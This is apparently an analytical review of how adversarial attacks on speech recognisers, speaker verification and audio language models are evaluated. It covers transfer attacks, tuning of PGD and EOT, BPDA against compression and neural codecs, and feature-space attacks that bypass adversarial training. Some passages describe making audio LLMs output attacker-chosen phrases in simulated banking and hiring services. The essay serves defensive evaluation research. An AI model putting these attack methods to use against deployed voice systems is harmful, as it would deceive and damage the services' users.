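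The average SNR of the successful attacks was 41.3 dB for the smallest English-only Whisper model but only 26.6 dB for the largest multilingual one. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help a model resist targeted attacks. The search may also have run out of steps, since four of the eight reductions would give roughly 26.6 dB. Olivier and Raj also weighted the loudness penalty four times as heavily for the larger models as for the two smallest sizes, so both model size and attack settings differ in this comparison. Running the attack longer on the largest model would show which explanation is right.

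Two of the reported averages, 29.5 dB and 26.6 dB, fall below the 30 dB required for a success. The success rates reported for those two models, 65% and 82%, therefore probably include some attacks that did not meet the criterion.

### When more steps stop helping

More steps helped less reliably when the attack had to transfer. AS2T found that extra steps generally improved transfer, but not for some pairs of models, especially those with different architectures. PGD with only a few steps transferred worse than one-step FGSM, and with more steps it overtook FGSM on only some pairs.

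The step size showed a similar pattern. For Xvector-C attacking Xvector-P, the best pair in the transfer grid, steps that were too small or too large reduced transfer. For HuBERT attacking a ResNet model, one of the worst pairs, the step size made almost no difference. The team concluded that the choice of models matters more than the attack settings, which agrees with the earlier evidence on surrogates. It also means an evaluator could test many settings on a poor surrogate, see no change and wrongly conclude that the attack was as strong as possible.

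Largely the same group found a case where extra steps made an attack worse. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 ways of processing audio before it reaches a speaker recognition model that might destroy the adversarial change. Seven were forms of lossy compression such as MP3. In one set of tests, they crafted the audio on the unprotected model and then tested it on the same model with the processing added. This works like a transfer attack in which the surrogate is the target without the processing.

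With Speex, a speech compression format, PGD succeeded on 92.8% of recordings after 10 steps but only 78.2% after 100. The attack was still making progress on the unprotected model, where the average loss rose from 46 to 67. But the change added to the audio grew little louder, and the later steps may have made it depend more on fine details that compression removes. The drop is probably not chance, though results likely vary somewhat between runs, since two sets of results with 50 steps and the same step size had success rates of 89.4% and 94.5%.

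The stopping rule is another attack setting. FAKEBOB, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, while PGD continues to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Both attacks changed the audio by a similar amount, with an SNR of roughly 31 dB, but the average loss was 0.9 for FAKEBOB and 67 for 100-step PGD. Speex compression reduced FAKEBOB's success rate to 12%, compared with 78% for PGD. An attack that barely succeeds on one model may also fail on another that differs only slightly.

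The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence parameter, $\kappa$, that sets the minimum margin by which the wrong speaker's score must lead. At $\kappa = 0$, the search can stop at the first wrong answer. With AAC compression at a variable bit rate, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 10 increased the success rate from 10.3% to 94.1%. The change to the audio became about 6 dB louder but was still very quiet, at 47 dB. A researcher who tested only $\kappa = 0$ might have recommended this compression as a defence.

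### Simulating the room

An attack played through a loudspeaker has to survive echo and background noise, so AS2T distorted the audio during the search. At each step it made ten copies with randomly chosen noise, echo or both, and used the gradient of their average loss. It then tested the finished audio under simulated conditions, including 325 echo patterns recorded in real rooms. The attack was untargeted, with a budget of 0.008, four times the budget in the first table.

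| Distortion simulated while crafting | Echo from real rooms | White noise, 10 dB | White noise, 0 dB | Background speech, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| Noise | 99.8% | 99.9% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Echo | 99.9% | 73.4% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Noise and echo | 100% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 100% |

The decibel figures compare the attack audio with the background noise, so 0 dB means they are equally loud. Under white noise at 10 dB, simulating noise and echo raised success from 7.5% to 99.8%. Simulating noise alone did just as well, so the echo added nothing in that test. The low rates in the top row also rule out the noise itself as the cause of the errors.

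Simulating noise at the original budget worked much better than increasing the budget, although it needed about ten times as many calls to the model per step. Without simulated noise, the attack succeeded only 63.5% of the time under the same white noise, even when the team nearly quadrupled the budget to 0.03. The simulated noise was exactly the kind used in the white-noise tests, but simulating it also improved the attack under music, background speech and sounds such as car horns.

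*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) tested similar settings with real playback. Protopopov crafted audio to make wav2vec 2.0 output a chosen sentence, played it through a portable speaker and recorded it on a laptop. The full method simulated more than 700 rooms, limited the audio to frequencies that ordinary speakers and microphones can handle, and shifted it by random amounts of time. Protopopov then left out one of these steps at a time.

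| Left out while crafting | Exact matches in 10 playbacks | WER against the attacker's sentence | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| Frequency limits | 2 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| Room simulation | 0 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

Each row describes ten playbacks of one audio file, so the difference between four and two successes could easily be due to chance. The effect of room simulation is much clearer, because without it the system recognized almost none of the attacker's sentence.

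Protopopov also found that penalising audible changes made the attack more successful, although he had expected the opposite. With no penalty, the full method produced no exact matches and a WER of 44%. The stopping rule may explain this, because without a penalty the search ended as soon as the attack worked in every simulated room, after about an hour. Adding the penalty kept the search running for 11.5 hours, which probably made the attack work by a wider margin. Running the search for the same length of time without the penalty would test this explanation.

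### Tuning an attack on a defended model

The defence study by Chen and colleagues is the clearest example of how much tuning can matter. They trained a speaker recognition model, AudioNet, to identify 251 people. One version's only defence was adversarial training, which means training on attacked recordings. Another also had their own defence, feature compression, which groups similar frames of the recording and replaces each group with its average.

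The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording gives a slightly different result each time, and so does the gradient. An attacker can reduce this randomness by running the model $R$ times and averaging:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \ell\big(f(g_{r_i}(x+\delta)),\, y\big),$$

where $g_{r_i}$ is the compression with the $i$-th random starting point. The standard attack used 100 steps, each a fifth of the budget, and averaged 50 samples per step on the randomised model. Chen and colleagues then varied the number of samples, the number of steps and the step size. They reported how many recordings the models still identified correctly, and the table converts this to attack success.

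| | Adversarial training alone | With feature compression |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no attack | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Success of standard attack | 46.2% | 14.5% |
| Success of tuned attack | 53.0% | 39.4% |
| Samples per step, standard / tuned | 1 / 1 | 50 / 275 |
| Step size as a share of the budget, standard / tuned | 1/5 / 1/40 | 1/5 / 1/20 |
| Model calls per recording, standard / tuned | 100 / 100 | 5,000 / 27,500 |

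Tuning made the attack on the model with feature compression 2.7 times as successful. Feature compression still helped, but its advantage over adversarial training alone shrank from about 32 percentage points to 14. On the model with adversarial training alone, smaller steps raised the attack's success rate by 7 points without more computation per recording.

The tuned results come from 1,000 randomly chosen recordings and the standard results from all 2,887. With 1,000 recordings, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, far too small to explain a 25-point rise. Choosing the best settings and measuring success on the same recordings may have raised the tuned rates slightly.

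Averaging matters so much because the random part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$. Going from 50 calls to 275 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. Suppose that for each audio sample, the useful part of the gradient is a twentieth as large as the typical random part of a single call, and that the random part follows a normal distribution. Averaging 50 calls then gives the right sign for about 64% of the audio samples, and averaging 275 gives it for about 80%. By the formula in the section on speech recognisers, an attack that gets a share $a$ of the signs right achieves $2a-1$ of the largest possible rise in loss. Each step therefore achieves 59% of that rise instead of 28%, which is more than twice as much.

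The same sample count can also be enough for one defence and too few for another. Chen and colleagues tested a third version of the model, which combined adversarial training with random noise added to the input. Averaging more than 50 samples made almost no difference against this noise defence, but the attack on feature compression kept improving until about 275. The standard attack therefore tested the noise defence more thoroughly. It succeeded 40.8% of the time against the noise defence and 14.5% against feature compression, where the tuned attack reached 39.4%. Tuning the step size might also raise the success rate against the noise defence, so the two defences may not be equally strong.

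The tuned attack may still not be the strongest. Chen and colleagues found that success levelled off at 100 steps, but they tested this with the larger step size and then kept 100 steps while trying smaller ones. Success fell again at the smallest sizes. With a step size of one hundredth of the budget, a sample can move from its original value to the edge of the budget only if all 100 steps go in the same direction, so the search may have needed more steps. Tuning the number of steps and the step size together would show whether it did, but would take a lot of computation, since the tuned attack already needs 27.5 million model calls for 1,000 recordings.

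Attacks tuned separately for each model took 27,500 calls on the model defended with feature compression and 100 on the undefended model. This difference measures how much more work feature compression makes for the attacker. On the defended model, tuning the attack raised the number of calls by a smaller factor, 5.5, because the standard attack already took 5,000.

Compression formats such as MP3 cause a different problem, because their rounding and other operations have no usable gradient. A common workaround applies the real compression when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the audio unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that this worked well at variable bit rates. A Carlini-Wagner attack that used it lowered the model's accuracy by 70 percentage points more with AAC, and 60 more with MP3, than the same attack crafted without the compression.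 The perturbation became at most 4.1 dB louder.

At constant bit rates, the workaround mostly failed. The attack could lower the model's accuracy only with changes about 20 dB louder for AAC and 18 dB louder for MP3. These formats alter the audio more, so assuming they leave it unchanged gives a poor gradient.

The gradient attack's failure against constant-bit-rate AAC is weak evidence of how well AAC would protect a real system. At constant bit rates, FAKEBOB, which needs no gradient from the compression, succeeded on 76.9% of recordings when its queries passed through the compressed system, up from 23.6% when they did not. At variable bit rates, FAKEBOB became less successful when its queries passed through the compression. Which kind of compression looks safer therefore depends on the attack.

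### Comparisons with rival attacks

These settings also affect comparisons between attacks. In the AS2T experiments, cross-entropy was more than twice as successful as the margin loss against the least similar speaker after two steps, at 46.6% to 21.5%. After five steps, the rates were 99.4% and 92.0%. Both comparisons use the same settings for each loss, but the two-step comparison mostly measures how quickly the losses work.

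Two recent papers seem to show a much larger distortion. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZQ-Attack, which hides a spoken command in a song without querying the target. It succeeded every time, with an average SNR of 21.91 dB on four online services and 19.67 dB on 16 public recognisers. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ZQ-Attack as a baseline for its new method, SMA. ZQ-Attack again succeeded every time, but its average SNR was only 2.92 dB, compared with 37.15 dB for SMA.

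The two papers share a first author and several other authors, so a rival team running ZQ-Attack badly is an unlikely explanation for its results. The tasks are also very different. In the SMA test, two synthetic voices speak different commands at the same time, and the attack has to make the recogniser transcribe one and ignore the other. SMA starts with a recording that already contains both voices, so only the small change it adds counts as noise. ZQ-Attack starts with a recording of only the voice to be ignored, so it has to add the other command itself, and everything it adds counts as noise.

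This accounting explains most of the gap. Suppose we scored SMA the way ZQ-Attack is scored, with the ignored voice as the original and everything else as the change. Because SMA's own contribution is tiny, the SNR would be almost exactly the loudness of one voice relative to the other. The experiment had 90 trials, one for each ordered pair of different commands from a set of ten. Swapping the two commands in a pair changes a ratio of $+d$ decibels to $-d$, so the average over all the trials is 0 dB. SMA would therefore score about 0 dB, slightly worse than ZQ-Attack's 2.92 dB.

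The drop from about 20 dB to 2.92 dB is therefore not evidence that ZQ-Attack was under-tuned, and the 34 dB gap to SMA does not measure how much quieter SMA is. There is better reason to suspect weak tuning of the Carlini-Wagner audio attack, another baseline in the same comparison. It succeeded in only 44% of the trials, although every trial had a solution, because adding the second voice, plus SMA's small correction, to the first voice produces the required transcript. The search may have stopped too early, or a limit on loudness may have excluded that solution. Readers can't tell which, because Fang and colleagues report the number of steps and the learning rate for SMA but not for the attacks they compared it with.

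## How attacks that ignore a defence make it look stronger

Chen and colleagues included the defence in every step of the search when they tuned their attack on feature compression. Many evaluators instead craft the audio on the undefended model, then switch the defence on and count how many attacks still work. This fairly estimates the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but an attacker who does know can craft audio to survive it.

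Some defences process the audio before it reaches the model. If $g$ is the processing and $f$ is the model, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. An attack crafted on $f$ alone doesn't account for $g$, so it may fail only because $g$ happens to destroy the change it made to the audio. The evaluator can craft the attack on $f(g(x))$ instead, but PGD needs a gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the system any safer.

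### When the gradient misleads the search

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers from one machine learning conference. The developers had claimed that the defences withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that damaging inputs still existed but following the gradient did not lead to them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits the developers had set.

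Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 100. Raising a sample from 1,210 to 1,211 leaves the output at 1,200, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet raising the sample by 100 would raise the output by 100. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) exploits this by running the real defence to get the model's output but computing the gradient through a smooth stand-in. If $g(x)$ stays close to $x$, the stand-in can simply leave the audio unchanged, as in Chen and colleagues' workaround for MP3 and AAC, which gives

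$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against random defences. It averages over many runs, as Chen and colleagues did against feature compression. One of the nine image defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers attacked it using a fixed set of random patterns, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% correctly. They said a wider attack was computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero.

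A defence can also look strong because its developers trained the model on the attack they later used to test it. One team converted pixel values into a coarse code and trained a classifier on examples from an attack designed for that code. The classifier was 80% accurate under that attack but 30% accurate under BPDA. Adversarial training without the code gave about 50% accuracy, so adding the code had made the classifier easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues later found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

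Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs in test results that an attack's search has failed. Attacks that don't use gradients may succeed more often than attacks that do, or allowing larger changes to the input may not raise the success rate. An attack may also fall short of 100% success with no limit on the changes, even though an attacker who can replace the whole input should always succeed.

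### Random noise as a defence for speaker verification

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared defences that add random noise to the audio to try to drown out the adversarial change. AudioPure, an earlier method, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to denoise signals. Bai and colleagues' own method, PnP, trains a network to choose part of the noise.

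The attack on an ECAPA speaker verification model used 50 steps of MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. The results are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns use the same attack settings and differ only in whether the attack's search ran through the defence.

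| Defence | No attack | Search ignores the defence | Search runs through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP, noise added directly | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP, one diffusion-style step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP, two diffusion-style steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise has the lowest error rate when the attacker ignores the defence, and the second highest when the attacker takes it into account. With 4,000 trials, the difference between plain noise (3.80%) and AudioPure (3.85%) in the middle column is negligible, so an evaluator who saw only that column would have considered them equally good and probably chosen plain noise, which is faster. In the last column, where the attacker takes the defence into account, their error rates differ by 31 percentage points.

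The same problem affects a conclusion about how AudioPure works. When Bai and colleagues removed its denoising stage, the error rate rose only from 3.85% to 4.05%, so they concluded that most of the protection comes from the noise. But they ran that test with the attack that ignores the defence. Plain noise gave almost the same result as AudioPure without denoising, yet it protected far less once the attack included the noise in its search. Denoising may therefore matter a great deal against an informed attacker. Or it may only make the gradient harder to follow, in which case a better search would remove its advantage over plain noise.

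Bai and colleagues computed gradients through the whole defended system but don't describe averaging over the random noise. Every defence in the table is randomised, so an attack with EOT might raise any figure in the last column, including the 9.35%.

*De-AntiFake* (2025) reports a similar uncertainty with the roles reversed. Speakers add small changes to their recordings to prevent voice cloning, and the cloner uses a diffusion model to remove them. The researchers had difficulty using BPDA to produce changes that survived this cleaning. They did not conclude that the cleaning was secure against such changes, because adaptive attacks had already beaten diffusion defences for images. They suggested that processing long audio in chunks, or using a faster approximation of the diffusion model to search for changes, might make those attacks work on speech.

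An informed attack can fail where an uninformed one succeeds. When Bai and colleagues played audio crafted through plain noise to the undefended model, the error rate was only 2.4%, compared with 69.35% for the ordinary attack. Against the defended model, the informed attack was effective and the ordinary one was almost useless.

### Neural codecs and the number of codebooks

Neural audio codecs, which compress speech with trained networks, also looked promising as defences. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the codec EnCodec stopped almost all attacks on an audio language model. The attackers had not prepared for the codec, and the paper warns that an attacker who knew about it could design a way around it. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) examines how much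 the choice of attack matters when a codec protects a speech recogniser.

A neural codec turns audio into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed table of possible values. It then applies a second codebook to the error left by the first, a third to the error left by the second, and so on, a method called residual vector quantisation. For example, if the number to encode is 0.6 and the first codebook contains 0, 1 and 2, the codec picks 1, leaving an error of −0.4. If the second codebook contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the codec picks −0.5 and reconstructs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. More codebooks give a closer reconstruction, preserving more of the speech but possibly also more of the adversarial change.

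If the input rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the codec makes the same choices and still reconstructs 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Prescott and colleagues compared three untargeted attacks that handle this differently:

- PGD ignores the codec and attacks the speech recogniser alone.
- BPDA with EOT runs the audio through the codec but computes the gradient as if the codec had left it unchanged. These codecs are not random, so EOT here averages over eight copies of the audio with slight noise added, to smooth out the jumps between codebook entries.
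- SoftVQ-PGD replaces the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted average of all of them during the search. The final test uses the real codec.

For an input $r$ and codebook entries $e_1, \dots, e_M$, SoftVQ-PGD gives entry $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. With the first codebook above and an input of 0.6, the weighted average is 0.67 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.88 at $\tau = 0.1$, compared with the real codec's choice of 1. The average changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker gets a gradient that reflects the positions of the codebook entries. Prescott and colleagues lowered the temperature from about 1 to 0.1 during the search, which brought the stand-in closer to the real codec.

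The table gives WER for PGD and for BPDA with EOT. Budgets are on a scale from −1 to 1. EnCodec and DAC use 6 codebooks and Mimi uses 32, so their bitrates are similar. The first row has no codec for an attack to adapt to, so it shows PGD at all three budgets.

| Defence | Whisper, PGD, 0.001 | Whisper, BPDA, 0.005 | Whisper, BPDA, 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, PGD, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA, 0.02 |
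|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD only) | 38.5% | 76.8% | 95.5% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 34.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.5% |

The neural codecs seem to protect both speech recognisers well, even from an attacker who knows about them, but the low error rates on Whisper are at least partly due to a poor search by the attack. BPDA with EOT reached a WER of only 7.1% through EnCodec with a budget of 0.005, while PGD audio made with a budget of 0.001 reached about 10.5%. Any change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so an informed attacker could do better by reusing the PGD audio. The same is true for DAC and Mimi, and the 95%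 confidence intervals do not overlap for any of the three codecs. Prescott and colleagues came to the same view by tracking the loss, which barely moved under BPDA with EOT and rose much further under SoftVQ-PGD.

BPDA probably worked poorly because a neural codec changes the waveform substantially. Bai and colleagues tested another codec, SpeechTokenizer, on clean speech, and Whisper transcribed the result with a WER of only 3.1%. Yet the difference between the two waveforms was almost as large as the speech itself (a ratio of 1.4 dB). A codec can preserve the words while changing nearly every sample, which breaks the assumption that $g(x) \approx x$.

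SoftVQ-PGD also goes against earlier advice. Athalye and colleagues found that computing both the output and the gradient with a stand-in for the defence made attacks much weaker against some image defences, so they kept the real defence for the output. SoftVQ-PGD uses its stand-in for both during the search, and it worked better than BPDA here.

The attack also affected how many codebooks seemed best. Under PGD, WER tended to follow a U shape, because the codec damaged the speech itself when it used very few codebooks and let through more of the adversarial change when it used many. An engineer relying on this test would choose an intermediate number. Under SoftVQ-PGD, WER was much higher with few or intermediate numbers of codebooks, and it often fell or levelled off as the number grew. DAC with Whisper was an exception. The intermediate number therefore looked best mostly because the test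 used PGD. Prescott and colleagues plot the SoftVQ-PGD results as curves without listing the values, but SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the highest WER of the three attacks at a budget of 0.005.

SoftVQ-PGD may not be the strongest attack either. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, although the same temperature can affect codecs differently. Some of the remaining differences between codecs could come from that choice.

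The wav2vec 2.0 results are less reliable because the attack was weak even without a codec. With full access and the largest budget, PGD raised WER to only 34.1%. Olivier and Raj had reached 84.4% on a wav2vec 2.0 Base model at an SNR of 25 dB, using only a surrogate. If the average amplitude of the speech is a tenth of its peak, a budget of 0.02 allows an SNR as low as 14 dB, so Prescott and colleagues' attack was probably louder. It also had better access to the model, yet it produced a much lower WER. The low WERs for wav2vec 2.0 behind a codec may be due as much to the weak attack as to the codecs.

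### Attacking speech features instead of samples

The comparisons above keep the type of change the same and improve the search. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests a different type of change. A trained encoder $E$ first turns the recording into features, numbers that describe the speech in each short frame. The attacker alters the features slightly, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates sound from such features, turns them back into audio:

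$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|.$$

The limit applies to the features, so individual audio samples may change by any amount. The search also penalises jerky changes in the features and excess high-frequency sound.

The researchers used the public Whisper-small model to craft every attack on English speech, then played the same audio to that model and to defended versions of it. The table shows WER for some of the attacks and defences. VMI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that also uses gradients at nearby points. The muting attack plays a short sound before the speech to stop Whisper from producing a transcript.

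| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2% | 39.2% | 27.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training cut WER under PGD from 61.1% to 8.7% but made almost no difference against the feature attack, so testing with PGD alone would make it look like a nearly complete defence. Three other forms of adversarial training gave similar results, with a WER of 67% to 71% under the feature attack. The vocoder itself caused few of the errors, since WER was only 6.6% when the researchers removed the part of the loss that causes transcription errors. The feature attack also transferred to other undefended speech recognisers, with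 a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 model and 40% on a HuBERT model.

On Chinese speech, adversarial training lowered the character error rate from 69% to 15% under PGD, but only from 72% to 67% under the feature attack. The Chinese results for AudioPure show an error rate of 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% under the muting attack, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

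### How the attack settings were chosen

A fair comparison needs similar effort on each attack. The researchers tuned every attack on the surrogate alone, trying 15 combinations of settings for PGD and 16 for the feature attack on separate validation recordings. For each attack, they kept the combination that caused the most errors on the surrogate while scoring at least 2.5 on each of three automatic measures that predict how listeners would rate the audio. All the iterative attacks ran for 50 steps.

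This rule prevents the researchers from picking whichever setting beats a defence, but the result still depends on the range of settings available. The rule selected the largest available PGD budget, 0.02, and the resulting audio scored between 2.76 and 3.31 on the three quality measures, well above the minimum. A larger budget might also have met the minimum and caused more errors.

Success on the surrogate was also a poor guide to success against the defences. The muting attack worked best on undefended Whisper-small but was almost useless after adversarial training. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM differed by about 1 percentage point on the undefended model and 14 points on the defended one. An evaluator could address this without using the target by choosing attack settings on a second public model that has had its own adversarial training.

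### Whether the feature attack breaks the rules

The developers of an adversarially trained speech recogniser can object that the feature attack tests something they never claimed. They trained the model to resist small changes to each audio sample, but the feature attack does not limit the size of those changes. Athalye and colleagues support this objection. They tested each defence within the limits its developers had set, because it is often easy to find damaging inputs outside those limits. They ask anyone who uses different limits to say so, so that readers know the results do not contradict the original claim.

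*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares the attacks by speech quality because, it argues, no single limit on samples or features would treat such different attacks equally. By that standard, the feature attack had no unfair advantage. Its audio scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59 on the three quality measures, better than PGD on each and close to the clean recordings. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech made errors in only 5.5% of words, and they heard no difference in 86% of the pairs of clean and altered recordings.

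The objection is right about the developers' claim, so the 71.3% does not show that adversarial training failed at its stated task. But people who buy a speech recogniser usually want it to correctly transcribe any speech that people can understand, however the audio has changed, and the PGD result of 8.7% would badly mislead them.

The objection does not apply to every attack in the comparison. MI-FGSM alters samples directly and used the same budget as PGD, 0.02, yet it caused a WER of 16.2% after adversarial training, almost twice PGD's 8.7%. VMI-FGSM, which also alters samples directly, reached 30.3%. PGD therefore understated the defended model's weakness even to the type of change that adversarial training is meant to resist. However, if the developers trained the model with a budget below 0.02, these attacks also exceed the limit used in training.

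A direct test of the developers' claim would run PGD on the adversarially trained model itself, within the budget used in training. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does not include this test because it studies attackers who have no access to the target. Such a test would probably give a result well above 8.7%, since models defended with TransferBreaker made far more errors once the attacker's surrogate copied the defence.

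## When a measured success rate is a lower bound

If the evaluator states what the attacker may know and do, and counts successes fairly, even a badly chosen attack gives a lower bound on the success rate of the best attack within those limits.

### The argument

Suppose an evaluator limits what the attacker knows about the target, how many queries they may make and how far they may change the audio. Many attacks fit within those limits, with different surrogates, losses and numbers of steps. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of one permitted attack $a$, and $S^*$ is the highest success rate that any permitted attack achieves, then $s(a)$ is a lower bound on $S^*$.

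Now let $W$ be the share of recordings that some permitted change to the audio would make the system get wrong. An attacker who can't see inside the target may be unable to find all of those changes, so $S^*$ can be smaller than $W$ but never larger. The system's worst-case accuracy, the share of recordings that it gets right under every permitted change, is $1 - W$. Together these give

$$s(a) \le S^* \le W, \qquad \text{worst-case accuracy} = 1 - W \le 1 - s(a).$$

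In the earlier example, where 8 of 100 attacks succeeded, worst-case accuracy on those recordings is at most 92%.

The surrogate and the attack settings affect only $s(a)$, because $S^*$ already covers every surrogate and setting that the limits allow. A distant surrogate or an untuned step size can therefore only widen the gap between $s(a)$ and $S^*$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues made this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They described the measured risk as "biased downwards" and called the gap the model's obscurity to the attack. One defence kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its developers had used, but 0% under a stronger one. They also warned that a transfer attack can miss a target's weaknesses even with an unlimited search, because it searches on a different model.

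The same reasoning applies to an average WER, and to results presented as upper bounds. *Hearing the Unspoken* treats PGD with access to the whole recording and the correct transcript as an upper bound for gradient attacks. PGD reached a WER of 17.0%, while the paper's own attack, which used only the first second of audio, reached 35.6% at the same SNR. An attacker with the whole recording could use the second attack too, so the best WER available to that attacker is at least 35.6%, and PGD's 17.0% is a loose lower bound. The researchers credit their attack's advantage to a language model's predictions of the upcoming words. Those predictions may help the attack, but they can't explain why an attacker who already knows the words does worse, whereas a poor PGD search can.

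### What can make the number too high

The inequality holds only if the reported number is the success rate of a permitted attack. Several common mistakes can raise the reported number above $S^*$.

One mistake is to apply the number to an attacker with tighter limits than the tested attack had. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, tried to make audio language models output a chosen phrase even after lossy compression. They altered the internal representation of a neural codec, EnCodec, and limited the change there instead of in the waveform. In a simulated banking service, the attack succeeded on 88% of recordings with the Qwen2-Audio model. The speech was on average about 6 dB stronger than the change, so the change had about half the amplitude of the speech. On one set of music recordings, the change was as strong as the music. The 88% is a sound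 lower bound for an attacker with the same limits, but not for one who must keep the change 27 dB below the speech. It is also not a lower bound for a transfer attacker, because Roh and colleagues used the target's weights, and audio crafted on one of their three models did not work on the other two.

The success rate of an attack with no size limit is not very informative. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that a well-configured Carlini-Wagner attack with no size limit always succeeded, so they compared the SNRs at which it did. These were 27 dB on an undefended DeepSpeech2 model and 5 dB on the defended version that forced the loudest change. Each SNR is a lower bound, because a quieter attack that they didn't find might also succeed.

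Errors on clean audio can also inflate the result. The wav2vec 2.0 model in *Hearing the Unspoken* had a clean WER of about 2% on the LibriSpeech speech collection and 26% on Common Voice. A WER of 40% under attack would mean a rise of 38 percentage points on LibriSpeech but only 14 on Common Voice. The researchers therefore compared the two collections by the rise in WER. They also played white noise at the same SNR, which changed the WER by no more than 0.2 points, so the attack's effect did not come from noise alone. Roh and colleagues avoided the problem by using only recordings of underqualified candidates in a simulated job-interview service, so a strong recommendation had to come from the attack.

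Clean errors, which the system makes on unmodified audio, should count in a claim about its worst-case accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the audio unchanged, but they are not evidence that the attack had any effect.

A lenient success criterion counts near misses as successes. Roh and colleagues required the model to output the target phrase word for word, ignoring only capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. They rejected a word error rate (WER) threshold because it inflated the apparent success rate and treated near misses unevenly across attacks. If the attacker wants the model to say "transfer the funds to account 4829" and it says "transfer the funds to account 4820", one of six words is wrong, a WER of 17%. The attack would pass a 20% threshold even though the money would go to the wrong account. Exact matching can also be too lenient. If the model answers "I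 can't transfer the funds to account 4829", the attack would count as a success because the refusal contains the whole phrase.

Some attack outcomes need a judge. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used a language model to decide whether a voice agent had given the attacker's chosen response. For an attack meant to silence the agent, it used a mechanical rule instead, counting the attack as successful if the agent was active in less than 5% of the audio frames for ten seconds. The paper's defence reduced attack success by a similar amount under both criteria, so the judge is unlikely to explain the reduction.

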